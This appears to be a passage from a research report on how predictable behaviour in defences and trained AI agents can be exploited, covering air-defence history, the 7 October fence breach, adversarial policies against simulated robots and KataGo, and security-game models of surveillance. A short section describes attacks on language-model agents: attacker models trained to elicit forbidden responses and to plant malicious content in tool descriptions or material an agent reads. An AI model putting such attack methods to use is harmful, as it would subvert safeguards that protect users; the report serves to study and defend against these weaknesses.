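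RUSI considers several explanations for that trend. Russia may be firing its missiles higher so that they come down faster. Doubling a missile's speed quadruples the force available for a turn, which would fit the reports of sharper manoeuvres. However, the newer Patriot interceptors can hit much faster missiles than these, so sharper turns should not defeat them. Russia may also have improved the decoys its missiles release, which would fool Patriot's sensors without making the missile's own path harder to predict. RUSI can't determine which explanation is correct. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung also reported an improvement in the rate in November 2025.

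The figures for 2026 are worse for Ukraine, but they are even weaker evidence about the effect of manoeuvring. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions of ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to late November, out of an estimated 331 launches. Over the same months, the Pentagon was holding up deliveries of Patriot interceptors, and a shortage of interceptors would lower the rate even if the missiles flew straight. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down seven in a single night on 27 August, just before this period. Manoeuvring probably makes interception harder, but the overall rates can't show by how much.

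### Provoking a known response

A radar crew has to transmit to find aircraft, but transmitting also reveals the radar's position to the enemy. In the early 1980s Syria stationed anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War*, they restricted Israeli reconnaissance and air cover. In the months before it attacked the missiles, Israel flew drones into the valley to make the Syrians switch on their radars, as Weapons and Warfare recounts. The Syrian crews did what air-defence crews are supposed to do when an unknown aircraft appears, and Israel used the signals to plot the batteries' positions and work out how to jam them.

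Israel struck on 9 June 1982. MiGFlug's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* gives the usual figures, which are that Israel destroyed 17 of 19 Syrian batteries and shot down 82 to 86 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own. doc.surf's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* says 29 of 30 batteries were destroyed, but Syria lost nearly all of them by either count.

The drones were only part of the reason for Syria's losses. The Syrians had left mobile launchers in the same places for months, so Israeli reconnaissance could have found many of them anyway. Israel had also been working on how to defeat surface-to-air missiles since the 1973 war. The Syrian aircraft were shot down in air battles after Syria sent up fighters to defend the missiles, so the difference between the two air forces explains their loss better than radar habits do.

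Crews can learn not to respond to deception, but this weakens their defences. In the 1991 Gulf War, Lambeth writes, the American-led coalition used surprise and deception to get Iraqi crews to switch on their radars, and fired more than 500 radar-seeking missiles in the first 24 hours. By the sixth day, Iraqi radar transmissions had fallen by 95%. The crews who stopped transmitting were safer, but they could no longer guide their own missiles by radar, which was much of what the coalition wanted.

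Serbian crews were better at this in 1999. They moved their batteries often and sometimes transmitted for only 20 seconds at a time. By the war's final week, NATO could confirm destroying only three of about 25 mobile batteries of one important type. The Serbs forced NATO to fly high and to use many sorties to guard against missiles. But avoiding predictable responses also made their missiles less effective. They fired many without radar guidance, and in 78 days their defences shot down only two aircraft with more than 800 missiles.

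### Staying below the trigger

An enemy who knows what triggers a response can also act just below that threshold, which may be a number in software or a person's sense of what is worth reacting to. The barrier between Israel and Gaza combined cameras, radar and other sensors with machine guns on towers. Soldiers in control rooms fired the guns remotely, so the weapons were not autonomous. A former surveillance soldier told PBS's *Failure at the Fence* that operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before acting, and that they usually scared away people who came close to the fence by firing near them.

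In the weeks before 7 October 2023, Hamas tested the fence with motorcycles, small bridges and explosives. One week before the attack it blew up a structural beam, and the Israeli military did not react, according to an Israeli television investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post. From each test that drew no response, Hamas learned something about what it could do without provoking one. Hamas had also trained fairly openly, publishing videos of its exercises, and Israeli intelligence had grown used to treating them as nothing more than exercises. According to the Middle East Institute, early reports suggested that on the morning of the attack, the attackers did not move along the border in a way that would immediately arouse suspicion.

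Hamas may have had no clear idea where the threshold lay and simply been lucky that nobody responded. Israel had warnings other than the tests. Its military intelligence had obtained a detailed invasion plan in 2018, and The Australian Jewish News' *Gaza fence limitations* reports an early official assessment that border guards did not act on an urgent alert that morning. A less predictable threshold would not have helped much if commanders had already decided that an invasion was unlikely.

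Once the attack began, Hamas drones dropped explosives on towers whose positions fighters had marked on maps. This exploited the equipment's location and Israel's dependence on it more than the equipment's behaviour. The accompanying rockets did exploit predictable behaviour, since troops took shelter as they were trained to. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* reports that this left the army partly blind.

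### Overloading a fixed allocation rule

Every defence has a limited number of weapons and people, and some rule for assigning them to threats. Suppose a missile battery has 16 interceptors ready and its crew always fires two at each incoming missile. An attacker who knows this can send eight missiles to empty the launchers and a ninth to hit the target.

On 7 October, Hamas broke through the fence in about 30 places, most of them within minutes. Dany Tirza, who once headed the military's fence administration, told PBS that the builders had designed the fence to stop one, two or three infiltrators, and that Hamas had cut the single control system for the whole area. The attackers killed around 1,200 people and took 240 hostages.

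The number of defenders and their readiness probably mattered at least as much as any rule. Three of the seven surveillance balloons were out of service, and only 14 tanks had crews. Officers told the Israeli investigation that the above-ground fence was meant to delay attackers for only 15 minutes. The Israeli military's inquiries found that concessions to Hamas had shrunk the buffer zone from a kilometre to 100 metres (Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*) and that the base at the Erez crossing was badly prepared (Ynet's *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*). The barrier might well have fallen even if its few guards had been less predictable.

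Russia fires ballistic missiles together with cruise missiles, drones and decoys, which forces Ukrainian crews to track many threats at once and ration their interceptors, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). But overloading the defences doesn't always work. On 9 July 2025, Russia sent 728 drones and 13 missiles, and Ukraine stopped 711 of the drones and 7 of the missiles, according to the Special Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2025). RUSI doubts that large salvos explain the fall in interceptions, because ballistic missiles are easy to tell apart from slower weapons and, on some readings of the data, Ukraine does better when Russia fires more of them.

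RUSI also notes that Ukraine tends to intercept either most of the missiles in an attack or none, so Russian planners can't use the average interception rate to work out how many to fire. This matters little against Ukraine, because Russia can try again, but in a war with NATO it might need to be sure of destroying certain targets on the first day.

### What human routines can show about software

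Most of these routines were followed by people, and it is not obvious how far the lessons apply to autonomous systems, but two probably do. First, an enemy who knows about a regularity also needs a way to exploit it. British gunners could see how the V-1 flew long before they could hit it reliably. Second, regular behaviour usually has a purpose, such as keeping bombers from colliding, so the people responsible for it may be slow to give it up.

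However, people notice when a routine is getting them killed. B-52 crews complained, and their commanders changed the plan in just over a week. Serbian crews decided for themselves when to keep their radars off. Software with a fixed policy will keep doing the same thing in every copy until someone changes it. A navy could lose several patrol boats to one trick before anyone ashore recognised it, but could then correct all the remaining boats with a single update.

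Software may also be harder for an enemy to predict than a bomber crew, especially if it acts on memory the enemy can't see, as the patrol boat did when it passed the trawler it had already inspected. We can't tell from the historical cases which effect is larger.

These historical cases are also a biased sample, because historians write about the routines that enemies exploited and rarely about the patrol that took the same road every day for a year and returned safely. The cases can therefore show that predictability is sometimes dangerous, but not how often. Nobody can refly the raid of 20 December 1972 by a different route and count the losses. With software, researchers can restart the same agent thousands of times, change one thing and see whether the opponent still wins.

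## How do attackers find exploitable behaviour in trained AI agents?

A watcher on shore could work out the patrol boat's rule in a few days because the rule is simple. A neural network contains no such readable rule, and it may make its worst mistakes in situations that no tester thought to set up. Researchers look for these mistakes by training a second program to play against the network thousands or millions of times, reinforcing whatever wins. The second program learns an adversarial policy, which beats one particular agent by steering it into situations it handles badly.

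### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually does more of whatever earns a reward. An attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Obtain a copy of the victim agent, or a way to play against it as often as necessary, and freeze it so that it stops learning.
2. Let a new program, which at first acts more or less at random, play a game against the victim.
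3. Give the new program a reward if it wins and a penalty if it loses or draws.
4. Adjust the program so that it becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to wins.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the program wins reliably or stops improving.

Nobody has to tell the program what the victim's weakness is, or even that it has one.

Exploitable behaviour is much easier to find when the victim is frozen, meaning that it has stopped learning. Two agents that learn at the same time must keep adjusting to each other, but an attacker can treat a frozen victim as part of the environment. Suppose that in situation *s* the victim takes action *b* with probability π(*b* | *s*), and that if the attacker does *a* while the victim does *b*, situation *s*′ follows with probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*). The probability that action *a* leads to *s*′ is then the sum of π(*b* | *s*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*,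 *a*, *b*) over all the victim's possible actions *b*. Because these probabilities are fixed, the attacker can use ordinary single-player learning methods. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trained attackers against an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, points out that a small neural network is enough.

Suppose the patrol boat turns east toward a decoy 80% of the time, and a raid succeeds 90% of the time if the boat turns and 10% of the time if it stays. Sending the decoy then gives the raid a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of success. The attacker doesn't need to know these figures, because a program that tries the raid often enough will find that decoys tend to lead to wins. This works even if the boat's choice is random, as long as its odds stay the same.

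Real systems often stay the same after deployment. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the attack it is named after, notes that engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds that a maker of drones or legged robots may go months or even years between updates, leaving every customer's copy open to the same attack in the meantime. Its attacks, all run in simulation, worked even when the attacker saw only part of the situation.

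### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

Many of the strongest game-playing agents learn by self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In theory, this can remove weaknesses because each copy exploits the other's mistakes. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Real training can fall short of this in several ways.

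An agent learns only from the situations that come up in its games. Two strong copies playing each other seldom make odd moves, so they seldom reach the positions that those moves lead to. If the patrol boat had trained only against raiders that race for the harbour entrance, nothing in its training would have covered a boat that drifts in circles.

Training can also go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always throws rock loses to a new version that always throws paper, which loses to one that always throws scissors, which loses to rock. Each new version beats the previous one but is just as exploitable. *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on training drones to chase and evade each other, lists this cycling as a known problem of simple self-play. An agent may also forget how to beat earlier opponents, or one side may collapse.

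Training may instead settle where neither player gains from a small change in strategy, even though a very different strategy would help. The attacker in the procedure above starts from random behaviour, so it is not limited to small changes from how the victim's usual opponents play.

Developers try to prevent these problems by training an agent against many earlier versions of itself, or against a "league" of varied opponents. *FightLadder* (2024) tested several such methods in fighting video games by freezing each trained agent and training an attacker against it. Most of the agents with two-player training were harder to exploit than one without it. But the attackers eventually beat all of them more than half the time, and beat the league-trained agent in 94% of games.

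More self-play can still help. The attackers in *Beyond Reasoning* gained less and less against later versions of the Liar's Poker agent. Such tests give only a minimum for exploitability, though, because an attacker may fail to find a weakness that exists.

### Simulated wrestling and football

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had already trained by self-play to control simulated robots. The games were sumo wrestling, a football penalty shootout, and one in which a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, and the attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long. Training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

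The adversarial blocker stopped the runner 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. Masking made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, whose success rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the masked runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time. The adversarial blocker, which did nothing to physically obstruct the runner, had therefore been winning through its effect on what the runner saw.

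The trained opponent had learned particular postures that the runner's network handled badly. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough. Opponents that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in sumo, although they did much better in the penalty shootout.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than an ordinary opponent did. Against four-legged "ant" robots the attack mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker can cause more confusion when it controls more of what the victim observes. Through its joints, a humanoid attacker controlled 24 of the numbers the victim observed, while an ant controlled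 15. This is only one comparison, and a four-legged robot may simply be harder to topple.

When the researchers retrained the runner against its attacker, the attacker's success rate fell to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new attacker won by lying where the runner would trip over it, so the retraining had at least forced the attacker to make physical contact.

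These robots may have been exploitable because they were not very good at their games, in which case better agents would have fewer weaknesses of this kind. Researchers could test this by attacking an agent that plays better than any human.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move, but if a player occupies every empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board.

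*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level once the search makes more than about 128 "visits", or steps of exploration, per move.

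The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can do, allowed the attacker only to place stones or pass during a game. KataGo's network did not change during the attack. While training and choosing its moves, the attacker could feed any position to a copy of that network and read the output, but it could not inspect the numbers inside the network. Anyone can get this much access because KataGo is open source.

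The researchers adapted KataGo's own training method. Their program learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's as well would have taught it to play like KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version. They moved it on to stronger versions as it began to win, and later gradually increased how deeply KataGo searched.

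The first attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. The attacker got KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, and then passed too. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass the way a human would, although some people blamed those settings for the losses. The researchers then wrote a fix that stopped KataGo from passing early. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the fixed version, so they trained a new attacker against it.

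The new attacker found a more interesting weakness. It first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the ring, trapping it between the wall and the small group. Finally, the attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

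KataGo has plenty of time to escape, for example by breaking through the wall. In one game the researchers analysed, the attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found the moves it needed. Yet KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often revises the estimate only one move before the capture.

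KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his misjudge groups of stones that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal games. The researchers found evidence for this when they changed a single stone to break such a loop. The change didn't affect who was winning or what the best move was, but KataGo's assessment of the position changed dramatically.

More searching made KataGo harder to beat, but did not save it.

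| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing fix | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing fix | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates rest on 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. In any case, ten million visits take over an hour per move on a very good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a better move in five positions where it had missed its last chance to win. It chose a losing move in all five.

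Training this attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or about six years on a single graphics processor of the type the researchers used as their unit. Much of that was unnecessary, since a version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 4.7% won about 65%. The full training run took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played.

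The researchers then tried the attacker on two other superhuman programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

People were better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each made 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs. Wu responded by training newer versions of KataGo on ring positions, which stopped the original attacker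 but not a retrained one.

### Why the attacker loses to amateurs

The program that beat KataGo is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the research team also beat it.

The attacker is specialised to a single opponent, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always throws paper because the opponent always throws rock. The attacker gives up much of the board early for one big capture, so a human opponent who sees the capture coming keeps the lead.

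The comparison with people was slightly unfair to the attacker, because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the attacker also did worse against versions of KataGo it hadn't trained against.

Many researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors relationships to fade as players of a real game improved, so that a program that beats professionals would also beat anyone they can beat. KataGo is a clear counterexample. So even if a navy's patrol boat defeats skilled crews in exercises, the navy can't assume it will cope with a clumsy opponent who knows one trick.

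Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but KataGo is not the only one that has been beaten. They report that Timbers and colleagues beat a replica of the program AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits.

### Drones, combat aircraft and language models

More recent work has taken the method closer to military systems, though much of it uses attackers mainly to train better defenders. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained pursuing and evading drones against mixtures of frozen opponents, then tested the learned controllers without retraining in 42 flights on two real drones, each 10 centimetres across. *AgilePE* also tested a pursuer and an evader on real drones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested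 its interceptors only in simulation, and warns that sensor noise and other disturbances could change their behaviour in the real world. Pursuit tactics learned in simulation can work on a small drone, so an adversarial policy probably can too, but none of these projects tried to exploit a drone that someone else had built.

An attacker can disrupt a victim using agents that belong to neither side. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained such agents to do this, including in the video game StarCraft II. For a patrol boat in a harbour, this would be like training passing traffic to get in its way. When the researchers retrained the victims against the attack, the training did not converge, and the victims also got worse at their normal task.

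*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) considers an attacker who imitates a drone's navigation policy from the unencrypted position reports it broadcasts, then uses the imitation to find small, damaging changes to the drone's inputs. The attacker tampers with the drone's data instead of moving something the drone can see, so this is not an adversarial policy in the strict sense. The tests were in simulation.

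The nearest equivalent in air combat comes from the simulated dogfights in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024). A learning agent trained against an opponent that followed hand-written rules, including one that kept it from flying too low. The agent learned to exploit this rule to defeat the opponent, presumably because an aircraft that has to pull up is easier to anticipate. A tester would regard the same rule as a sensible safety feature. The agent came out ahead against all eight versions of the opponent tested, but its results fell sharply against some of them.

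Air forces are interested in agents trained this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes how one decisively beat a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials. The wider American programme later flew full-scale aircraft, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). The US Air Force also plans to deploy more than a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters. But the survey still lists transfer to real aircraft as an unsolved problem.

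Limiting an agent to a few behaviours may make it easier to exploit. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each simulated aircraft only a few basic behaviours, such as engaging, attacking and defending, because simple tactics are more robust. An opponent would also have fewer behaviours to learn, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the aircraft easier to defeat.

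Attackers act on language-model agents through text. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacking model uses reinforcement learning to learn how to get forbidden responses from a defending model, adapting after each reply. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use outside tools. Its attacker can plant malicious content in a user's request, a tool's description or the material the agent reads while working. The defending agent trains at the same time to resist these attacks.

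Training an attacker alongside a defender also affects which weaknesses it finds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that an attacker trained on its own repeated a few types of attack, whereas one trained alongside a defender produced a much wider range. A tester who trains only an attacker may therefore miss many weaknesses.

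Language models can also exploit one another in games of strategy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had them play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and reported "concerning vulnerabilities" from its persuasion experiments, which tried persuasion on a single, fairly small model.

None of these studies attacked a fielded weapon. The wrestling robots, dogfights and StarCraft battles were simulated, and the small drones were laboratory hardware. KataGo comes closest to a fielded system, because many players and professionals use it, and Pelrine beat a version that the research team did not run.

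### From the Go board to combat

The KataGo attacker needed about a million games against the program it was going to beat. An enemy could not raid a harbour that many times. Losing a game of Go uses only a little electricity, but an enemy whose raid fails may lose a boat and its crew, and may also alert the defender.

An enemy could try to get round this by training in a simulator. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) provides an open-source simulator of long-range air combat with models of the American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22. A policy trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of fights when transferred to four other aircraft, after the researchers adapted the flight controls to each, so some tactics work across aircraft. However, an enemy would also need a good imitation of the opposing software, and the Go results suggest that errors in the imitation would make an attack much less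 effective. The attacker won 82% of games against KataGo even at a million visits per move, but only about 5% against the two programs it had not trained on.

Data for building such an imitation are hard to get. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), developers already find data from real aircraft scarce, expensive and often classified, and they rely on simulations realistic enough for what an agent learns to carry over to real aircraft. An enemy would face the same difficulty and have less information. Capturing a working copy of the system would remove much of this difficulty, as would buying one if the manufacturer exports it.

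Go also has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board and know every legal move. In combat, the weather changes, sensors fail, and a commander who sees something odd may recall the system. The ring attack takes more than a hundred moves to set up, so a human supervisor who understood the game would have had time to step in. An exploit that depends on one exact sequence of events would probably not last long in combat. But the ring attack is a general idea, which is why Pelrine could use it from different starting positions and against different programs. A crew could learn a similar method from a computer and then use it without the computer's help.

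The lack of fixed rules also helps the attacker in one respect. An enemy at sea can drop decoys, make smoke, jam a radar or do something nobody has thought of, so self-play in a simulator will cover a much smaller share of the situations the patrol boat might meet than KataGo's training covered in Go. Weaknesses are probably more common in such a system, though each one is harder to find and less dependable. Wide use doesn't guarantee that weaknesses will be found, either. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before they found it.

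The navy that owns the boat can train attackers against it far more easily than an enemy can, because it has the software and can run as many simulated raids as its budget allows. An enemy without a copy of the software has to start from what it can see from the shore. Training attackers in simulation could be one way for the navy to meet the American directive's requirement for testing against adaptive adversaries.

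## How much must an enemy observe before it can exploit a system?

Training the attacker that beat KataGo took about a million games, while two Norwegian share traders learned to beat an automated trading system after a few trades. One reason for the gap is that KataGo's weakness was much harder to find. How much an enemy must observe also depends on its access to the system, how precisely it needs to know the system's behaviour, and the resources each attempt requires.

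### What each kind of access allows

An enemy that captures a working copy of the patrol boat's software can run it through the same situation a thousand times, then change one detail and see whether the boat's choice changes. If the boat chooses at random, the enemy may be able to read the odds from the program instead of estimating them.

In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested leading programs for no-limit Texas hold'em, a game too large for anyone to calculate the best possible counter-strategy. Their shortcut, local best response, requires a program's odds of betting with every possible hand. A spectator can't see all of this, because it includes how the program would have bet with hands it doesn't hold. The method uses those odds to estimate which cards the program holds, then picks the bet that would do best if both players checked or called for the rest of the hand. This crude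 method won more from the programs than it would have if they had folded every time.

An enemy that cannot look inside a system may still be able to run it as often as needed, perhaps because the enemy has bought an export version with locked software. This is enough to train an adversarial policy, since training needs only the results of many contests.

An enemy that practises on a similar system can prepare a list of tricks but can't be sure that any will work on the real target. The attacker trained against KataGo won only about 5% of its games against two other Go programs. A few live encounters can then show which tricks carry over, but they are rarely enough to find a weakness from scratch.

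Passive watching is usually the easiest and safest method, but a watcher sees only the situations that happen to arise. If the nearest vessel in the harbour is usually also the fastest, the watcher can't tell which property attracts the patrol boat. The enemy could find out by sending one slow decoy closer to the patrol boat than any other vessel.

### How many sightings are enough

An enemy that knows the boat follows a fixed rule, and can see everything the rule depends on, needs only one sighting to learn how the boat responds in that situation. But the enemy usually has to guess that the rule is fixed. Even after seeing 30 identical responses in a row, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the boat does something else less than about 10% of the time.

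Random behaviour takes longer to learn. Suppose the boat patrols the east channel on 75% of nights and the west channel on the rest, choosing independently each night. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, a watcher needs roughly 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² sightings. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the watcher needs 3.84 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 72 sightings. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many.

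But an enemy that only wants to know which channel to avoid can pick the one the boat has used more often, without working out an accurate percentage. After watching for nine nights, it has a 95% chance of picking the right one.

| What the enemy wants to know | Sightings needed |
|---|---|
| How a rule known to be fixed responds in one situation | 1 |
| Which channel the boat prefers, with a 95% chance of being right | 9 |
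| The share of nights in the east channel, to within 10 points | about 72 |
| The same share, to within 5 points | about 288 |

After nine nights, the enemy will probably send its raid west, where it will avoid the boat three times in four. Watching longer to get a more precise estimate is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. For example, an enemy that will attack only if it has at least a 70% chance of avoiding the boat has to distinguish 75% from just under 70%, which could take hundreds of nights.

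The sightings also have to be independent. If the boat picks a channel on Monday and keeps to it all week, an enemy that watches for seven nights learns little more than it would in one. If the navy changes the odds of using each channel in the meantime, the old sightings may mislead the enemy.

### When more watching stops paying

Researchers often study this problem with a Stackelberg security game, a model in which a defender commits to a randomised schedule and an attacker learns its probabilities before choosing a target. The usual justification for assuming the attacker knows these probabilities is that the defender acts every day and so becomes known for a particular mix of actions. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that this justification holds only if the attacker watches for some time before acting.

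*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who can watch for only a limited number of days. At Los Angeles International Airport, for example, attackers might drive around for 20 days noting which entrances have checkpoints, then strike a week later. The attacker starts with a belief about the schedule and updates it after each observation. In the simplest version, the attacker acts as if they had already seen each option once. Suppose a patrol boat guards one of two channels each night. An attacker who sees it in the east channel on three nights out of four estimates the chance of finding it there as (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%.

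Watching more does not always help the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a defender can guard only one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. If the attacker watches once, it strikes whichever target it saw unguarded. The defender then does best by guarding each target about half the time, which limits the average loss to 0.497. If the attacker watches twice and sees each target guarded once, it believes both are equally well protected and strikes the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which reduces the average loss to 0.469.

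This approach works only if the defender knows how long the attacker watched, and An and colleagues warn that it could backfire if the estimate is slightly off. They tested the effect of wrong estimates in 100 randomly generated games with payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker had made only one observation, a defender who assumed the attacker knew the schedule perfectly did 49.3 points worse than one who planned for a single observation. After ten observations, the gap was still 26.2 points. An attacker who knows little tends to assume that all targets are about equally well guarded and attack the most valuable one, so the defender should put extra guards there.

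Overestimating how much the attacker had seen usually did less harm than underestimating it. The defender lost 21.3 points when it planned for ten sightings and there had been one, compared with 41 when it planned for one and there had been ten. It probably did better than a navy would, because it knew what the attacker had believed before making any sightings, which a navy would rarely know.

A follow-up the next year by An, Brown and colleagues, *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, lets the attacker decide after each sighting whether to strike or keep watching. Each further sighting reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount *c*, to reflect burdens such as the risk of capture, but changes the attacker's estimate less than the one before, so watching eventually stops being worthwhile. If success is worth at most *M* more than failure and the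 defender has *N* possible deployments, an attacker with the same simple starting belief should never keep watching after more than *M*/*c* − *N* − 1 sightings.

In the harbour, *N* is 2. If a successful raid is worth 12 points more than a failed one and the enemy loses 0.3 points for each night of watching, the limit is 12/0.3 − 3, or 37 nights. If the enemy finds a way to watch that loses it only 0.1 points a night, such as paying a local fisherman, the limit rises to 117 nights. The attacker may well stop much earlier. Zhang and Luo's *Security Games with Partial Surveillance* considers an attacker who also reduces its risk by watching only some of the targets.

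The defender can learn from the attacker too. In 2009 Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala studied how a defender could learn what an attacker values by trying different schedules and seeing how the attacker responds. In 2014 Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia gave a method whose number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, including the number of targets. But each trial requires the attacker to reveal its choice of target, and in a real harbour the defender might have to suffer a raid to learn it.

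Most of these models assume that the attacker learns the odds of each guard placement but cannot see where the guards are when it strikes. An and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a complex attack takes too long to plan around a single sighting. But *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) describes attackers who notice whether a target has guards as they approach it, or hear from an insider. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if the attacker sees the defender's current choice before acting, randomising can do no better than the best fixed choice. An enemy with a fast drone already in the air may need only to see the patrol boat go east tonight, while one that knows only the odds might gain nothing from them if the navy has chosen the optimal mix.

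### Attacking with only a partial view

An enemy may also see too little of each encounter to exploit the system. Ma and colleagues tested how much this protects a team of agents. In their main simulation, slow "predators" worked together to catch faster "prey". The attacker controlled the prey, and the victims were the predators, whose policy was frozen.

The researchers restricted the attacker's view by deleting observations at random, as a faulty sensor might, or by hiding predators beyond a certain distance. In a second simulation, a forest hid whatever was inside it. With their method, SUB-PLAY, the attacker learns a separate policy for each number of predators it might see, so with three predators it learns four policies, from none visible to all three. Some of these cases come up rarely, so the method lets each policy learn from experience in similar cases. During an attack, the prey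 switch policies as predators come into view or disappear.

On average, the attacks reduced the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of normal, depending on the type of restriction. In one set-up, the predators caught prey that moved by a simple rule in about 90% of episodes. They caught the attacker's prey in 58% of episodes when the attacker was missing a quarter of its observations, and in 64% when it couldn't see the predators at all.

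A blind attacker could do so well because it still received a reward at each step of the simulation, from which it could learn what worked. The prey in these simulations tended to flee at full speed to the edge of the map in different directions, which doesn't require a good view of the pursuers. Similarly, raiders in thick fog might discover, without ever seeing the patrol boat, that one approach to the harbour usually succeeds.

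An enemy using this method would need many encounters with the system, though. SUB-PLAY's attackers saw little but could play as often as they liked, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on repeated contact as a limitation. For one type of learning algorithm, training the attackers took about 46 minutes on average, compared with 32 hours for the victims, but this was in fast simulation. The learned tactics were also specific to the victims they were trained against. Against predators that followed hand-written rules, the trained prey were slightly easier to catch than prey that followed a simple rule.

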